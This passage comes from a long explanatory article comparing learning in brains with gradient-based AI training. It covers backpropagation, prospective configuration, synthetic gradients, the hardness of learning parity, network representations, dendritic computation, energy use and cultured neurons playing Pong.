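However, the gradients did not appear in the order backpropagation computes them, from the deepest layer to the earliest. In the main network the team studied, the gradients of all layers matched the brain best at the same moment. Their layout was also wrong, since gradients from deep layers tended to match the first visual areas. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, even though they come to represent images in similar ways.

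That conclusion goes further than the data. The gradients came from networks with their own weights and training objectives, and a brain that used backpropagation to reduce some other error would produce different ones. The correlation behind the reversed layout was only −0.27. The timing recordings were sampled every 33 milliseconds, so a quick backward sweep could look simultaneous. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their scans can't resolve cortical layers or individual synapses. The results count mainly against the idea that the brain copies these networks' backward pass step by step, which few theorists propose.

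### Do untrained networks look more like the brain?

Evidence that seemed even more damaging came in April 2026, when Leutenegger reported that an untrained network resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than the same network trained by backpropagation. Using scans of three people looking at 720 images, Leutenegger measured how differently the network and the brain each responded to the two images in every pair, then checked how well the two sets of differences agreed. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. That would suggest that learning by backpropagation makes a network less like an early visual system.

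In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (November 2026), Leutenegger later traced this finding to how the scans were processed. All 720 images came from one scanning session, so the brain responses shared a pattern unrelated to any particular image. Removing that pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When Leutenegger instead fitted each network's features to the brain responses, the trained network did better, as it also did in all eight people in a second set of scans.

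A simple measure of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did, so comparing networks with V1 is a poor way to find out how the brain learns. In the April study, three of the trained networks matched an area that responds to objects better than the untrained one did, but the results couldn't distinguish the learning rules. Different rules can lead to similar representations, so a network that resembles the brain needn't have learned as the brain does.

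### Activity first, weights afterwards

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain learns in the opposite order from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time. Predictive coding networks naturally behave this way.

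In their example, a bear visits a river, where it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it can still smell the fish. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A small network shows why the order matters. The sight of the river, an input of 1, activates a middle cell, which predicts the sound and the smell. All three weights are 1, so the network predicts 1 for both, but the correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the middle cell to the sound and also the weight from the river to the middle cell. Lowering the second weight weakens the smell prediction, which was right.

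With prospective configuration, the middle cell first settles at 2/3, the average of the values implied by the sight (1), the silence (0) and the smell (1). At that level it predicts too little smell, so the smell weight goes up while the other two go down. The table uses step sizes of 0.3 and 0.9 so that both rules unlearn the sound by a similar amount.

| | Expected sound (should be 0) | Expected smell (should be 1) |
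|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Prospective configuration disrupts less of what the network has already learned, which could help an animal that has to learn from single events in a changing world. Song and colleagues report that the rule fits patterns in several human and animal learning experiments. It may be the most attractive candidate for a biological learning rule that needs less experience.

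This method still goes downhill. In the example, the three weights change in a direction about 23 degrees from the steepest descent. The extra computation goes into choosing a better downhill step, which a program can do as well as a brain can. The main drawback on an ordinary chip is the time the network needs to settle.

### Learning from a single event

Some learning in the brain doesn't look gradual. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and a cell can acquire its spot in a single visit. This happens when a long electrical surge in the cell's outer dendrites strengthens inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists call this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

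This mechanism differs from textbook gradient descent, which makes many small changes. It also helps with delays, since a synapse that was active a few seconds ago can still get credit for what happens now. According to O'Reilly, the surge comes from inputs that act as a training signal, and the new connections are mostly temporary. He sees the process as a quick way to read out representations that slower learning in the same systems has already built.

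But gradient descent can also learn in one step. If a single cell adds up weighted inputs *x* and misses its target by *e*, changing the weights by *ex*/|*x*|² corrects the answer immediately. That is an ordinary gradient step with a large step size. The same change causes interference, because it shifts the answer to any other input *x*′ by *e*(*x*·*x*′)/|*x*|². In the two-weight network used earlier to show catastrophic interference, the whole correction for task B carries over to task A. If each memory instead uses 100 active cells and any two memories share only two of them, 2% of the correction carries over. Fast learning therefore depends heavily on how a memory system represents events, as well as on the rule that changes its synapses.

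Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that how fast animals learn depends on the time between rewards. In standard gradient descent, an example has the same effect whether the previous one came a second or an hour ago. If an animal learned from each reward in proportion to the wait before it, it would learn as much from five rewards in an hour as from fifty.

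This makes it harder to compare learners by the number of examples they need. Spacing rewards ten times as far apart would make an animal look ten times as efficient, though it took just as long to learn. A trainer could easily make a program's step size depend on the time since the last reward, but this would help only if rare events carry more information, as they may in an animal's life.

### Would the brain's rule be a better one?

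Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and then spent decades looking for a version the brain could use, suggested in 2023 that backpropagation may be better than whatever rule the brain uses. People who believe the brain uses a different one usually assume the brain's is superior. Hinton's reason was that large language models know far more than any one person, although they have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so backpropagation might be better at packing knowledge into a network.

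Hinton compares how much networks know per connection, while the dispute about data is over how much skill a learner gains per example. A learning rule that suits an enormous network with little experience may do badly in a smaller network with far more experience, and vice versa. So both sides can be right, with backpropagation making better use of connections and the brain making better use of experience.

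Backpropagation also demonstrably wastes data under some conditions. *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) compares it with synthetic gradients, where each unit learns to predict the feedback it will get and passes that prediction back. Backpropagation sends back the exact feedback from one example, including whatever was accidental about it, whereas a prediction based on many examples averages out some of the accidents. A value function helps a learner driver in much the same way.

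For a method that averages its feedback over *n* examples, the expected squared error in the estimated gradient is

(ρ² + ν²)/*n* + *b*²,

where ν² is the variation in feedback that a unit could have predicted from its own inputs, ρ² is the variation that it couldn't, and *b* is any systematic bias. Backpropagation has no bias but keeps all of ρ². Synthetic gradients can reduce ρ², but bad predictions introduce bias.

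Zhang and colleagues prove when each method is better, assuming that every unit's own inputs are enough to predict its average feedback. If that feedback has no uncertainty, no unbiased method of this kind can beat backpropagation. If the feedback is uncertain, ideal synthetic gradients need fewer samples than backpropagation. The uncertainty can come from noisy feedback, units that behave randomly, or sparse connections that let each unit receive input from only part of the layer before it.

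The advantage of synthetic gradients over backpropagation can be very large. In one constructed example, a layer passes on *d* features and each specialised unit in the next layer uses only *k* of them. Backpropagation's squared error is 2^(*d*−*k*) times as large, so with ten features and units that use three, it needs 128 times as many samples for an equally accurate gradient. Tests on more realistic problems showed smaller benefits. When 40% of its rewards were wrong, a sparse network learned to read handwritten digits from fewer samples with synthetic gradients than with backpropagation. Similar networks also did better with synthetic gradients in maze games when they had few attempts to learn from before each update.

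The brain seems to meet at least some of these conditions. Its neurons are noisy, and each one connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. It isn't known whether a neuron's inputs are enough to predict its feedback, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption for artificial networks too. Their experiments were also small.

If the brain does gain its efficiency this way, it has a better learning rule than backpropagation but is still doing gradient descent. Synthetic gradients estimate the slope differently, but the weights still move down it. Developers could adopt them without changing anything else about how they train models. Language models may be suitable, since the next word in a text is partly unpredictable and many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues, a model of this type trained on deliberately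 noisy text reached a lower loss with synthetic gradients than with backpropagation alone.

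## Are there things gradient-based training cannot learn in principle?

A better estimate of the slope would let a model learn from fewer examples, but it wouldn't help with a task that gradient descent can't learn at all. Training can fail in three ways: no setting of the weights produces the skill, gradient descent never finds a setting that does, or finding one takes more examples than anyone has. We can't use a proof about one of these failures to draw conclusions about the other two.

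Mathematicians dealt with the first around 1990, when they proved several versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded region, and any margin of error ε, however small. There is then a network with one layer of hidden units for which

|*f*(*x*) − Σ *a*ᵢσ(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)| < ε

for every input *x* in the region. The *a*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights, and σ is the response curve of each unit, which can be almost any curve that isn't a polynomial. A large enough network can therefore represent practically anything. But the theorem doesn't limit how large the network has to be, and in the worst case it is little more than a lookup table. It also guarantees only that the right weights exist, not that training will reach them.

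If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient training method can always find a network's best weights. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that networks of reasonable size can compute anything a computer can compute in reasonable time, including a cipher with a secret key. If gradient descent always found the best weights, it could learn the cipher from examples and break modern cryptography. The same assumptions rule this out for any efficient learner, presumably including brains.

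### A hidden subset of bits

The standard hard case for gradient descent is a task called parity, which is much simpler than a cipher. Someone secretly picks a subset of *n* bit positions. The learner sees random *n*-bit strings, each labeled by whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd number, and has to label new strings.

Suppose the subset is bits 3, 8 and 21 out of 30, and the learner guesses 3, 8 and 22. The guess gives the wrong answer whenever bits 21 and 22 differ, which is half the time. Getting two of the three bits right therefore scores 50%, the same as getting none right.

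Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on this parity task with one hidden layer of 10*n* units. A layer of 1.5*n* units can represent any parity, so the networks were more than large enough. They did worse as *n* grew, and at around 30 bits they still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The explanation takes only a few lines of mathematics. Let *p* be the network's output and *h* the correct label, written as +1 or −1. If the error is ½(*p* − *h*)², the slope for a weight *w* is the average of (*p* − *h*)·∂*p*/∂*w* over all inputs. Only the average of *h*·∂*p*/∂*w* depends on the hidden subset, and this is the correlation between the label and ∂*p*/∂*w*. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so ∂*p*/∂*w* can't correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with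 all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of (∂*p*/∂*w*)², and each parity's share is tiny. Adding up over the weights gives

variance of the gradient across possible subsets ≤ *G*²/2ⁿ,

where *G*² is the average squared length of the list of all the ∂*p*/∂*w*, or anything larger.

With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion subsets, so changing the subset typically moves the gradient by no more than about *G*/33,000. A gradient estimated from *B* examples has a random error of roughly *G*/√*B*, which would be larger than that difference until *B* approached a billion. The bound holds for every network design, so adding layers or units doesn't help.

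The same difficulty affects any learner that sees only noisy averages over the data, including gradient descent with approximate gradients. In the statistical-query framework, which computer scientists use to study such learners, the learner specifies a quantity computed from an example and its label, and receives the average of that quantity to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can usefully test only about 1/τ² possible subsets. At a tolerance of 0.01 that is 10,000 subsets, so 30 bits would take on the order of 100,000 queries and 100 bits about 10²⁶.

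A learner that looks at examples one by one has a much easier time. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if bit *i* is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation in the *s*ᵢ, where 1 stands for any odd sum and 0 for any even sum. With three bits, the string 100 with the label "odd" gives *s*₁ = 1. The string 110 with the label "odd" gives *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1, so *s*₂ = 0. The string 011 with the label "odd" gives *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1, so *s*₃ = 1. For 30 bits, about 32 random examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

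Gradient descent seems to need about a billion examples here, while a method from a first course in linear algebra needs 32. This apparent proof of a qualitative gap relies on conditions that can easily fail.

### When the limit disappears

One condition is that the answer could depend on any subset of the bits. If it depends on only a few, there are far fewer possibilities, since four bits can be chosen from 30 in 27,405 ways and three in 4,060. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested many network designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with subsets of two, three or four. With a suitable step size, gradient descent solved every combination of design, input length and subset size within 100,000 steps on at least a fair share of attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent that depends on the subset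 size. This is close to the best that any statistical-query method can do.

In these experiments, accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose sharply. Random search would produce the same pattern, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck, which Barak and colleagues never saw in a million runs. They show that gradient descent was gradually strengthening the relevant connections the whole time, without any visible effect on the error. A researcher who stopped training halfway would have concluded that the network could not improve further.

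A few dozen examples are enough in principle to learn the parity of a small subset of bits, but gradient descent needs far more. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), it needs on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples for a subset of *k* bits. Solving equations for the subset also works, but fails if a few labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe this noisy version of parity is hard for every learner, even for small subsets, and that several cryptographic schemes depend on this. An animal with unreliable senses would normally face the noisy version.

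Training can also avoid the averaging. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that similar average gradients don't prove that gradient descent must fail, because the gradients on single examples contain enough information to reconstruct the subset. Abbe and colleagues then worked out when a network can use this information. Let *b* be the number of examples in each gradient step and ρ the precision of the gradient. If *b*ρ is less than 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any efficient method of learning from examples, including the one that solves equations. If *b* is much larger than log(*n*)/ρ², gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries.

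At a precision of about one part in a thousand, gradient descent has its full power with batches of up to about 120 examples, and loses it with batches well into the millions. A learner that updates after every example needs only a little over three bits of precision. Similarly, gradient descent that goes through the same *m* examples at every step can imitate any method that learns from *m* examples if its precision is finer than 1/(8*m*), so in principle it needs no more data than that method does.

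This is a strong reply to the ceiling claim. If the brain learns by any efficient algorithm, some network trained by gradient descent can imitate it. Whether organisms do things no algorithm can do is a separate dispute. But the reply is less useful in practice, because the proof uses a specially designed network. Gradient steps copy individual examples into its weights, and other parts of the network carry out the imitated method. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset, but the designer has to know which method to build in. Nobody has shown that an ordinary network with random starting weights would develop this design through training. Abbe and colleagues add that developers often train with only a few bits of precision, which makes the limit on large batches more relevant.

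### Steps and small changes

Teachers usually show students intermediate steps as well as questions and final answers. If the subset has four bits, a teacher could give the parity of the first two and the parity of the other two, then combine them. Each step involves only two values, and 30 bits contain only 435 pairs.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that training on intermediate steps makes parity much easier to learn. Without those steps, any gradient method with limited precision needs a great many updates. A one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training also penalizes errors in the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct result of each step before attempting the next. It can also learn efficiently from its own steps if it uses extra data to check them. *Learning to Think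 from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a setting in which worked steps make even a noisy parity tractable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already found something similar with pictures. Each example was a set of *k* small images of a line, and the network had to work out whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. Networks trained on both the final answer and the slope of each line did well within 2,500 steps. For larger *k*, networks trained only on the final answer made no progress even after 20,000 steps. Both groups had the same design and used gradient descent.

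Experience can help even without a teacher, because one moment usually resembles the next. If one bit of a string changes and the label changes too, that bit must be in the subset. Changing each of the thirty bits once would therefore reveal the whole subset. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) shows that gradient descent can efficiently learn functions of a few hidden bits when each example is a small random change to the last. The hardness results assume that examples arrive independently, which is roughly true of shuffled training data but far from true of what an animal sees. In the simulated chick chambers, too, networks failed to learn shape when the researchers shuffled the images.

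### Would a brain do better?

No evidence shows that animals can learn hidden parities from examples. The closest study may be one cited in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), in which an insect and a simple neural network sorted quantities into odd and even. That task is different because every item counts, whereas a hidden parity depends only on a subset that the learner must find.

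People would probably do badly as well. Someone who looked through 40 random 30-bit strings would be very unlikely to notice that bits 3, 8 and 21 determined the label. A person who knew linear algebra could find those bits with pencil and paper by following a procedure they had learned at university. A language model can do the same if the 40 examples are in its context, because it then has each example separately, not just an average, and can write a program to solve the equations. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) discusses a more general approach in which a language model proposes candidate programs to explain a set of examples. Writing out the steps also helps a model get around the limit on how much its fixed number of layers can compute in one pass.

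The brain's own learning rule may face the same obstacle. If brains learn by trial and error, as García Fernández and colleagues argue, each synapse changes based only on a noisy average over many trials, which is very close to a statistical query. These theorems therefore show real weaknesses in a way of learning, but they give no reason to think that animals are free of them.

Parity is also unusual in that changing any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer, so knowing only some of them is no better than guessing. In contrast, a child who has learned that most dogs have four legs and fur can already recognise dogs better than chance. Gradient descent works well on tasks like this, where partial knowledge improves performance.

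### The same picture from two different networks

Gradient descent might also find weights that give the right answers but organise the knowledge badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The paper compares it to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different copies of the same routine throughout a program.

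Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the most interesting as parents, and got a new generation of variations. A small network generated each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a researcher can draw any hidden unit's activity across all positions as a picture.

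One line of breeding had produced a network that generates an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it to generate the same skull. The trained network's image was almost identical to the original.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The gradient-trained network had irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network made the mouth open or one eye wink, whereas changing a weight in the gradient-trained network only distorted the picture.

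Kumar and colleagues think such disorder could make networks worse at creative work and further learning. A network that has stored the two halves of a face separately cannot easily generate a different symmetrical face. If a model uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another in physics, improving the first does not improve the second. Han and McClelland's chess experiment, in which models memorised eight comparisons without building the ranking behind them, fits this description quite well.

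Gradient descent isn't clearly the cause, and the researchers say the problem is probably not exclusive to it. In earlier work, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target image without human guidance. The skull's ancestors had become symmetrical long before anyone could see a skull in them, and later generations built on that symmetry. So the important difference may be the order in which features were discovered, or the lack of a fixed goal.

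Two later studies used gradient descent to get more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed duplicate units and retrained the rest. At certain depths the networks became partly orderly, but training never reached the evolved solution, even though the network could represent it.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first. In one version it had to squeeze each unit's entire pattern of activity through just two numbers. The main network then minimised

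error on the task + λ × error of the compression,

where λ sets how much tidiness matters. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced units that followed the butterfly's symmetry much better, though the results varied between runs and the butterfly's small body came out slightly worse. Two of the researchers had also worked on the skull paper, which had suggested that good organisation might require an open-ended search. The butterfly suggests that an extra term in the error can do at least part of the job.

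Tidier networks also learned faster. The team trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks memorise their half quickly but take far longer to solve the other half. Solving it took a median of 98,000 steps with ordinary weight decay and 8,000 with the best version of the new method. Both groups had the same problems to learn from, so the method reduced the number of training steps, not the number of examples. Whether it would let a network learn from fewer examples remains to be tested.

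### Are large models disorganised too?

Training a network to draw a single skull does little to make it learn that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on trillions of skulls might unify the network's knowledge, or might just add more special cases.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) gives more encouraging evidence that gradient descent can teach a network to track the separate parts of its data. The team trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Tracking every combination of the processes would take 242 dimensions of network activity, compared with 10 for tracking each process separately. The trained network used about 11. When the team added noise that made separate tracking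 less accurate, the networks still began by tracking the processes separately. The data were artificial and had cleanly separable parts, but the training was ordinary gradient descent on next-token prediction.

The evidence from language models is mixed. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Better training may have given GPT-4 one general method of addition, or may only have covered more cases, and its answers alone can't show which. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They also cite studies that found orderly structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week, and suggest that models may organise common topics well and rare ones badly.

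If so, the damage should be worst at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little to train on. Kumar and colleagues expected models to be clumsy there. Mathematics no longer seems to fit that expectation, since models have begun to produce new results steadily. But a model can practise mathematics on as many problems as its developers can generate and check, so it may have plenty of experience even where people have written little. A field with few examples and no quick way to check an answer would be a better test of the hypothesis.

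## Does it matter that brains are living tissue and AI runs on chips?

Engineers could write new drives, memory systems or learning rules into a program if they knew enough about how brains use them, but they can't write in living tissue. If people's advantage came from the tissue itself, better algorithms and larger networks might never close the gap.

The usual reason for doubting that living tissue matters is that a computer could, in principle, simulate a brain. A brain learns through physical changes in its cells, and physicists describe such changes with equations that a computer can solve as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. Synapses often fail to pass on signals and people learn anyway, so simulation errors smaller than this noise shouldn't matter. The simulation would soon diverge from the brain it copied, but it would still behave like a human brain. Given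 a person's experience, it should learn as much as a person does.

The argument would fail if brains relied on physics that no computer can calculate. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that they do, but few neuroscientists agree, and nobody has found such a process in a nerve cell.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't follow that today's methods will match people. Nobody has the wiring diagram or the rules that a simulation would need, and a simulated brain wouldn't be a bigger language model. The gap between animal learning and today's gradient-based training could still be one of kind. But if a chip can run the brain's learning process at all, the medium matters only because it affects how much computing power the simulation needs, which depends on how much detail it has to include.

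Estimates of the hardware needed to match a brain vary widely. In the comments on Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a computer engineer allowed one byte for each connection in the brain, or 68 terabytes in total. The engineer estimated that the hardware would cost perhaps $50 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A simulation that followed the electric currents along every branch of every cell would cost vastly more.

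### How much one nerve cell does

A unit in an artificial network just adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a response curve. A pyramidal cell, the main type of nerve cell in the cortex, receives thousands of synapses across its branching dendrites, where signals interact before they reach the cell body.

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated such a cell is by training artificial networks to imitate one. They took a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, fed it random input for over 200 hours of simulated time, and trained networks to predict in which milliseconds it would fire. The work is the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

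The network the team describes most fully had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network gave a higher probability of firing to the correct one 99.1% of the time. Of the 75 networks the team trained on this cell, only those with five to eight layers were accurate enough to count as good imitations.

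Most of the difficulty in imitating the model nerve cell came from NMDA receptors, which let more current into the cell when the nearby membrane is already active. Two neighbouring synapses can therefore have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When the team removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it. A network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate a much simpler textbook model of a nerve cell.

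There are two good reasons to doubt that a brain is equivalent to a network several hundred times larger than its cell count implies. Beniaguev calls the size of the imitating network an upper bound, because a smaller one might exist that training didn't find. Some of the detail the network reproduces may also be useless to the brain. Byrnes points out that engineers need equations with 22 parameters to describe a real transistor, although the chip's operation depends only on whether the transistor is on or off.

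The study also didn't test how many nerve cells it would take to imitate one small artificial network to the same accuracy. If that number is large too, the original result partly reflects how hard it is to imitate one kind of device with a very different one. A network might also need fewer artificial units per cell to imitate a whole circuit, since it could skip whatever doesn't affect the circuit's output.

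Some of the detail seems useful. A standard test is to respond when exactly one of two inputs is active. An artificial unit that fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold θ can't do this. Firing for either input alone requires *w*₁ and *w*₂ each to be greater than θ, and staying silent when neither is active requires θ to be at least 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit fires when both are active.

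A preprint from June 2026, *What can a neuron compute*, describes a single simulated pyramidal cell that passes this test, works out whether ten bits add up to an odd number, and classifies images and sounds far better than a simple unit. The researchers trained the cell by gradient descent, using a deep network as a stand-in for it to calculate how to adjust the strength and position of each synapse. So gradient descent can still be used with richer units. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), which announces a related study of human cells, suggests that developers could build AI from such units.

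Researchers have begun to gather evidence about what cells do in a living animal, as opposed to what they could compute after such training. In October 2026, Xu Ninglong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a study in *Science* of mice that had to classify sounds by a hidden rule. Whenever a mouse worked out the rule, the researchers changed it without warning. According to ScienceNet.cn's *人脑为何比AI更灵活* (2026), the team recorded the cell body and the outermost dendrite of the same pyramidal cells. The cell body mainly carried information about the sound, and the dendrite mainly carried the rule the mouse had inferred.

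The team then used light to activate other cells that suppress the dendrites. An earlier version of the work, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), concludes from this that the cell body needs the dendrite's information about the rule to sort sounds flexibly.

The experiment doesn't show why people learn from so much less data than AI, although ScienceNet.cn presents it as a cellular explanation. It located the rule in the dendrite, but another part of the brain may have worked the rule out and sent it there. The researchers also didn't compare how many examples mice and networks need. A language model's attention layers already combine a rule from one part of the input with a question from another, so the mouse may be doing something similar with different components.

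Other experiments connect dendrites more directly with learning. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that activating cells that inhibit these dendrites made it harder for animals to relearn a task after the rule changed, but did not affect what they had already learned. In July 2026, Attila Losonczy and colleagues reported that activity in dendrites can diverge from activity in the cell body, depending on the animal's goal. The Transmitter's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* calls this the first evidence from living animals that the two play separate roles in computation.

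Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that "a neuron itself is already a neural network". If so, the brain is a larger and deeper network than its cell count suggests. That would be a difference of degree, and it would strengthen the case that current models are too small. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that counting each synapse as one parameter overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For instance, the brain may need ten neighbouring synapses to make one working connection. Nobody yet knows which correction is more accurate.

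### Energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A training cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 125 megawatts, including cooling, which is enough power for about six million brains.

Part of this difference comes from the number of operations rather than the medium. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and accounts for 1.25 kilowatts. That is 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule (one watt for one second), so Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training operations would have used about 350 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 in its first twenty years, a hundred-thousandth as much. But on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, training Grok 4 also took 800 times as many operations. Dividing 100,000 by 800 leaves a factor of about 125 for the medium. Across Carlsmith's main range, that factor runs from about 1 to 12,500.

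The data traffic that Sutton complained about accounts for part of this factor. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that nerve cells store and process information in the same place. According to an estimate in the discussion of Byrnes's post, about 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. A chip that had to fetch one byte from memory for each signal would need to move 10¹⁴ bytes a second. A high-end gaming chip moves about 10¹², so the fetching alone would take about a hundred of them.

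Running many copies of a network together takes much less energy per copy than running one alone, because the chips can fetch each weight once for all of them. A commenter on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that 1,000 chips could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network for about a kilowatt each, 50 times the 20 watts a brain uses. Engineers can also put memory next to the processor without using living tissue. Intel's experimental chip Loihi does this, and it can adjust its own connections as it runs.

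Byrnes doesn't think energy matters much. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour to run, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

Energy use may still indirectly affect how many examples a learner needs. Because computation in tissue takes so little energy, evolution could produce an enormous network that does a lot of computation on each experience. Developers, who pay for every operation, chose smaller networks and more data. In that case the medium helps explain the gap, but chips that were cheaper to run would shrink it.

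### Knowledge that dies with its owner

Geoffrey Hinton pointed out a further difference in 2022, when he introduced the term "mortal computation". Two digital chips with the same weights behave in the same way, so a model's knowledge can outlast the machine it runs on. Making chips behave identically takes extra energy, because every transistor has to switch reliably between two clearly separate states.

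Hinton proposes letting the hardware be imprecise instead. A device could represent activity as voltages and weights as conductances (how easily current flows through a component). The current through each component is then the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add together. This uses very little energy, but no two devices are quite alike, so each has to learn to use its own components, including their faults. Its weights would be useless in any other device, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, as a person's knowledge is lost at death.

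Backpropagation works poorly on such hardware because it needs an exact description of the calculation it is correcting. Hinton was looking for learning rules that don't need one. If brains face the same problem, they may use a different rule because backpropagation is impractical in living tissue, and that rule wouldn't necessarily work better than backpropagation on a chip.

Digital weights also let copies of a model pool their experience. A thousand copies can each read different documents and work out how their weights should change. The training software averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each benefits from documents it never saw. If the model has a trillion weights, each exchange carries a trillion numbers. A person has to put what they know into sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each, and the listener still has to learn from them.

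Pooling doesn't reduce the total number of examples a model needs, but developers only have to supply them once, whereas every child has to start again. A learner that can't inherit its parents' knowledge is under strong pressure to learn from few examples, so mortality may be part of the reason brains became so efficient.

### Nerve cells in a dish

The most direct test of whether the medium matters is to compare living cells and software on the same game. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compares them on a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Researchers at the company Cortical Labs and several universities grew about a million cortical cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the game. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem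 cells.

The researchers used eight electrodes to signal the ball's position to the cells, with the choice of electrode indicating its height and the pulse rate its distance. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle. Winning at Pong isn't rewarding to cells, so the researchers needed a substitute for reward. They gave the culture a brief, regular pulse after a hit, and four seconds of random stimulation followed by a four-second rest after a miss. They hypothesised that cells would reorganise their activity to make their input more predictable.

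A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session. The researchers gave three well-known reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) 70 rallies each, and repeated this with 150 random starting points. They also tried three forms of input, ranging from a full image to a signal with little more information than the cells received.

The cultures averaged longer rallies than any of the algorithms, and only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer between the first five minutes and the last fifteen. In a follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues let the algorithms train for tens of thousands of games, and all three eventually overtook the cells. The researchers suggest that scale alone may not be enough to match biological learning, and that AI may need different algorithms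 or even a different medium.

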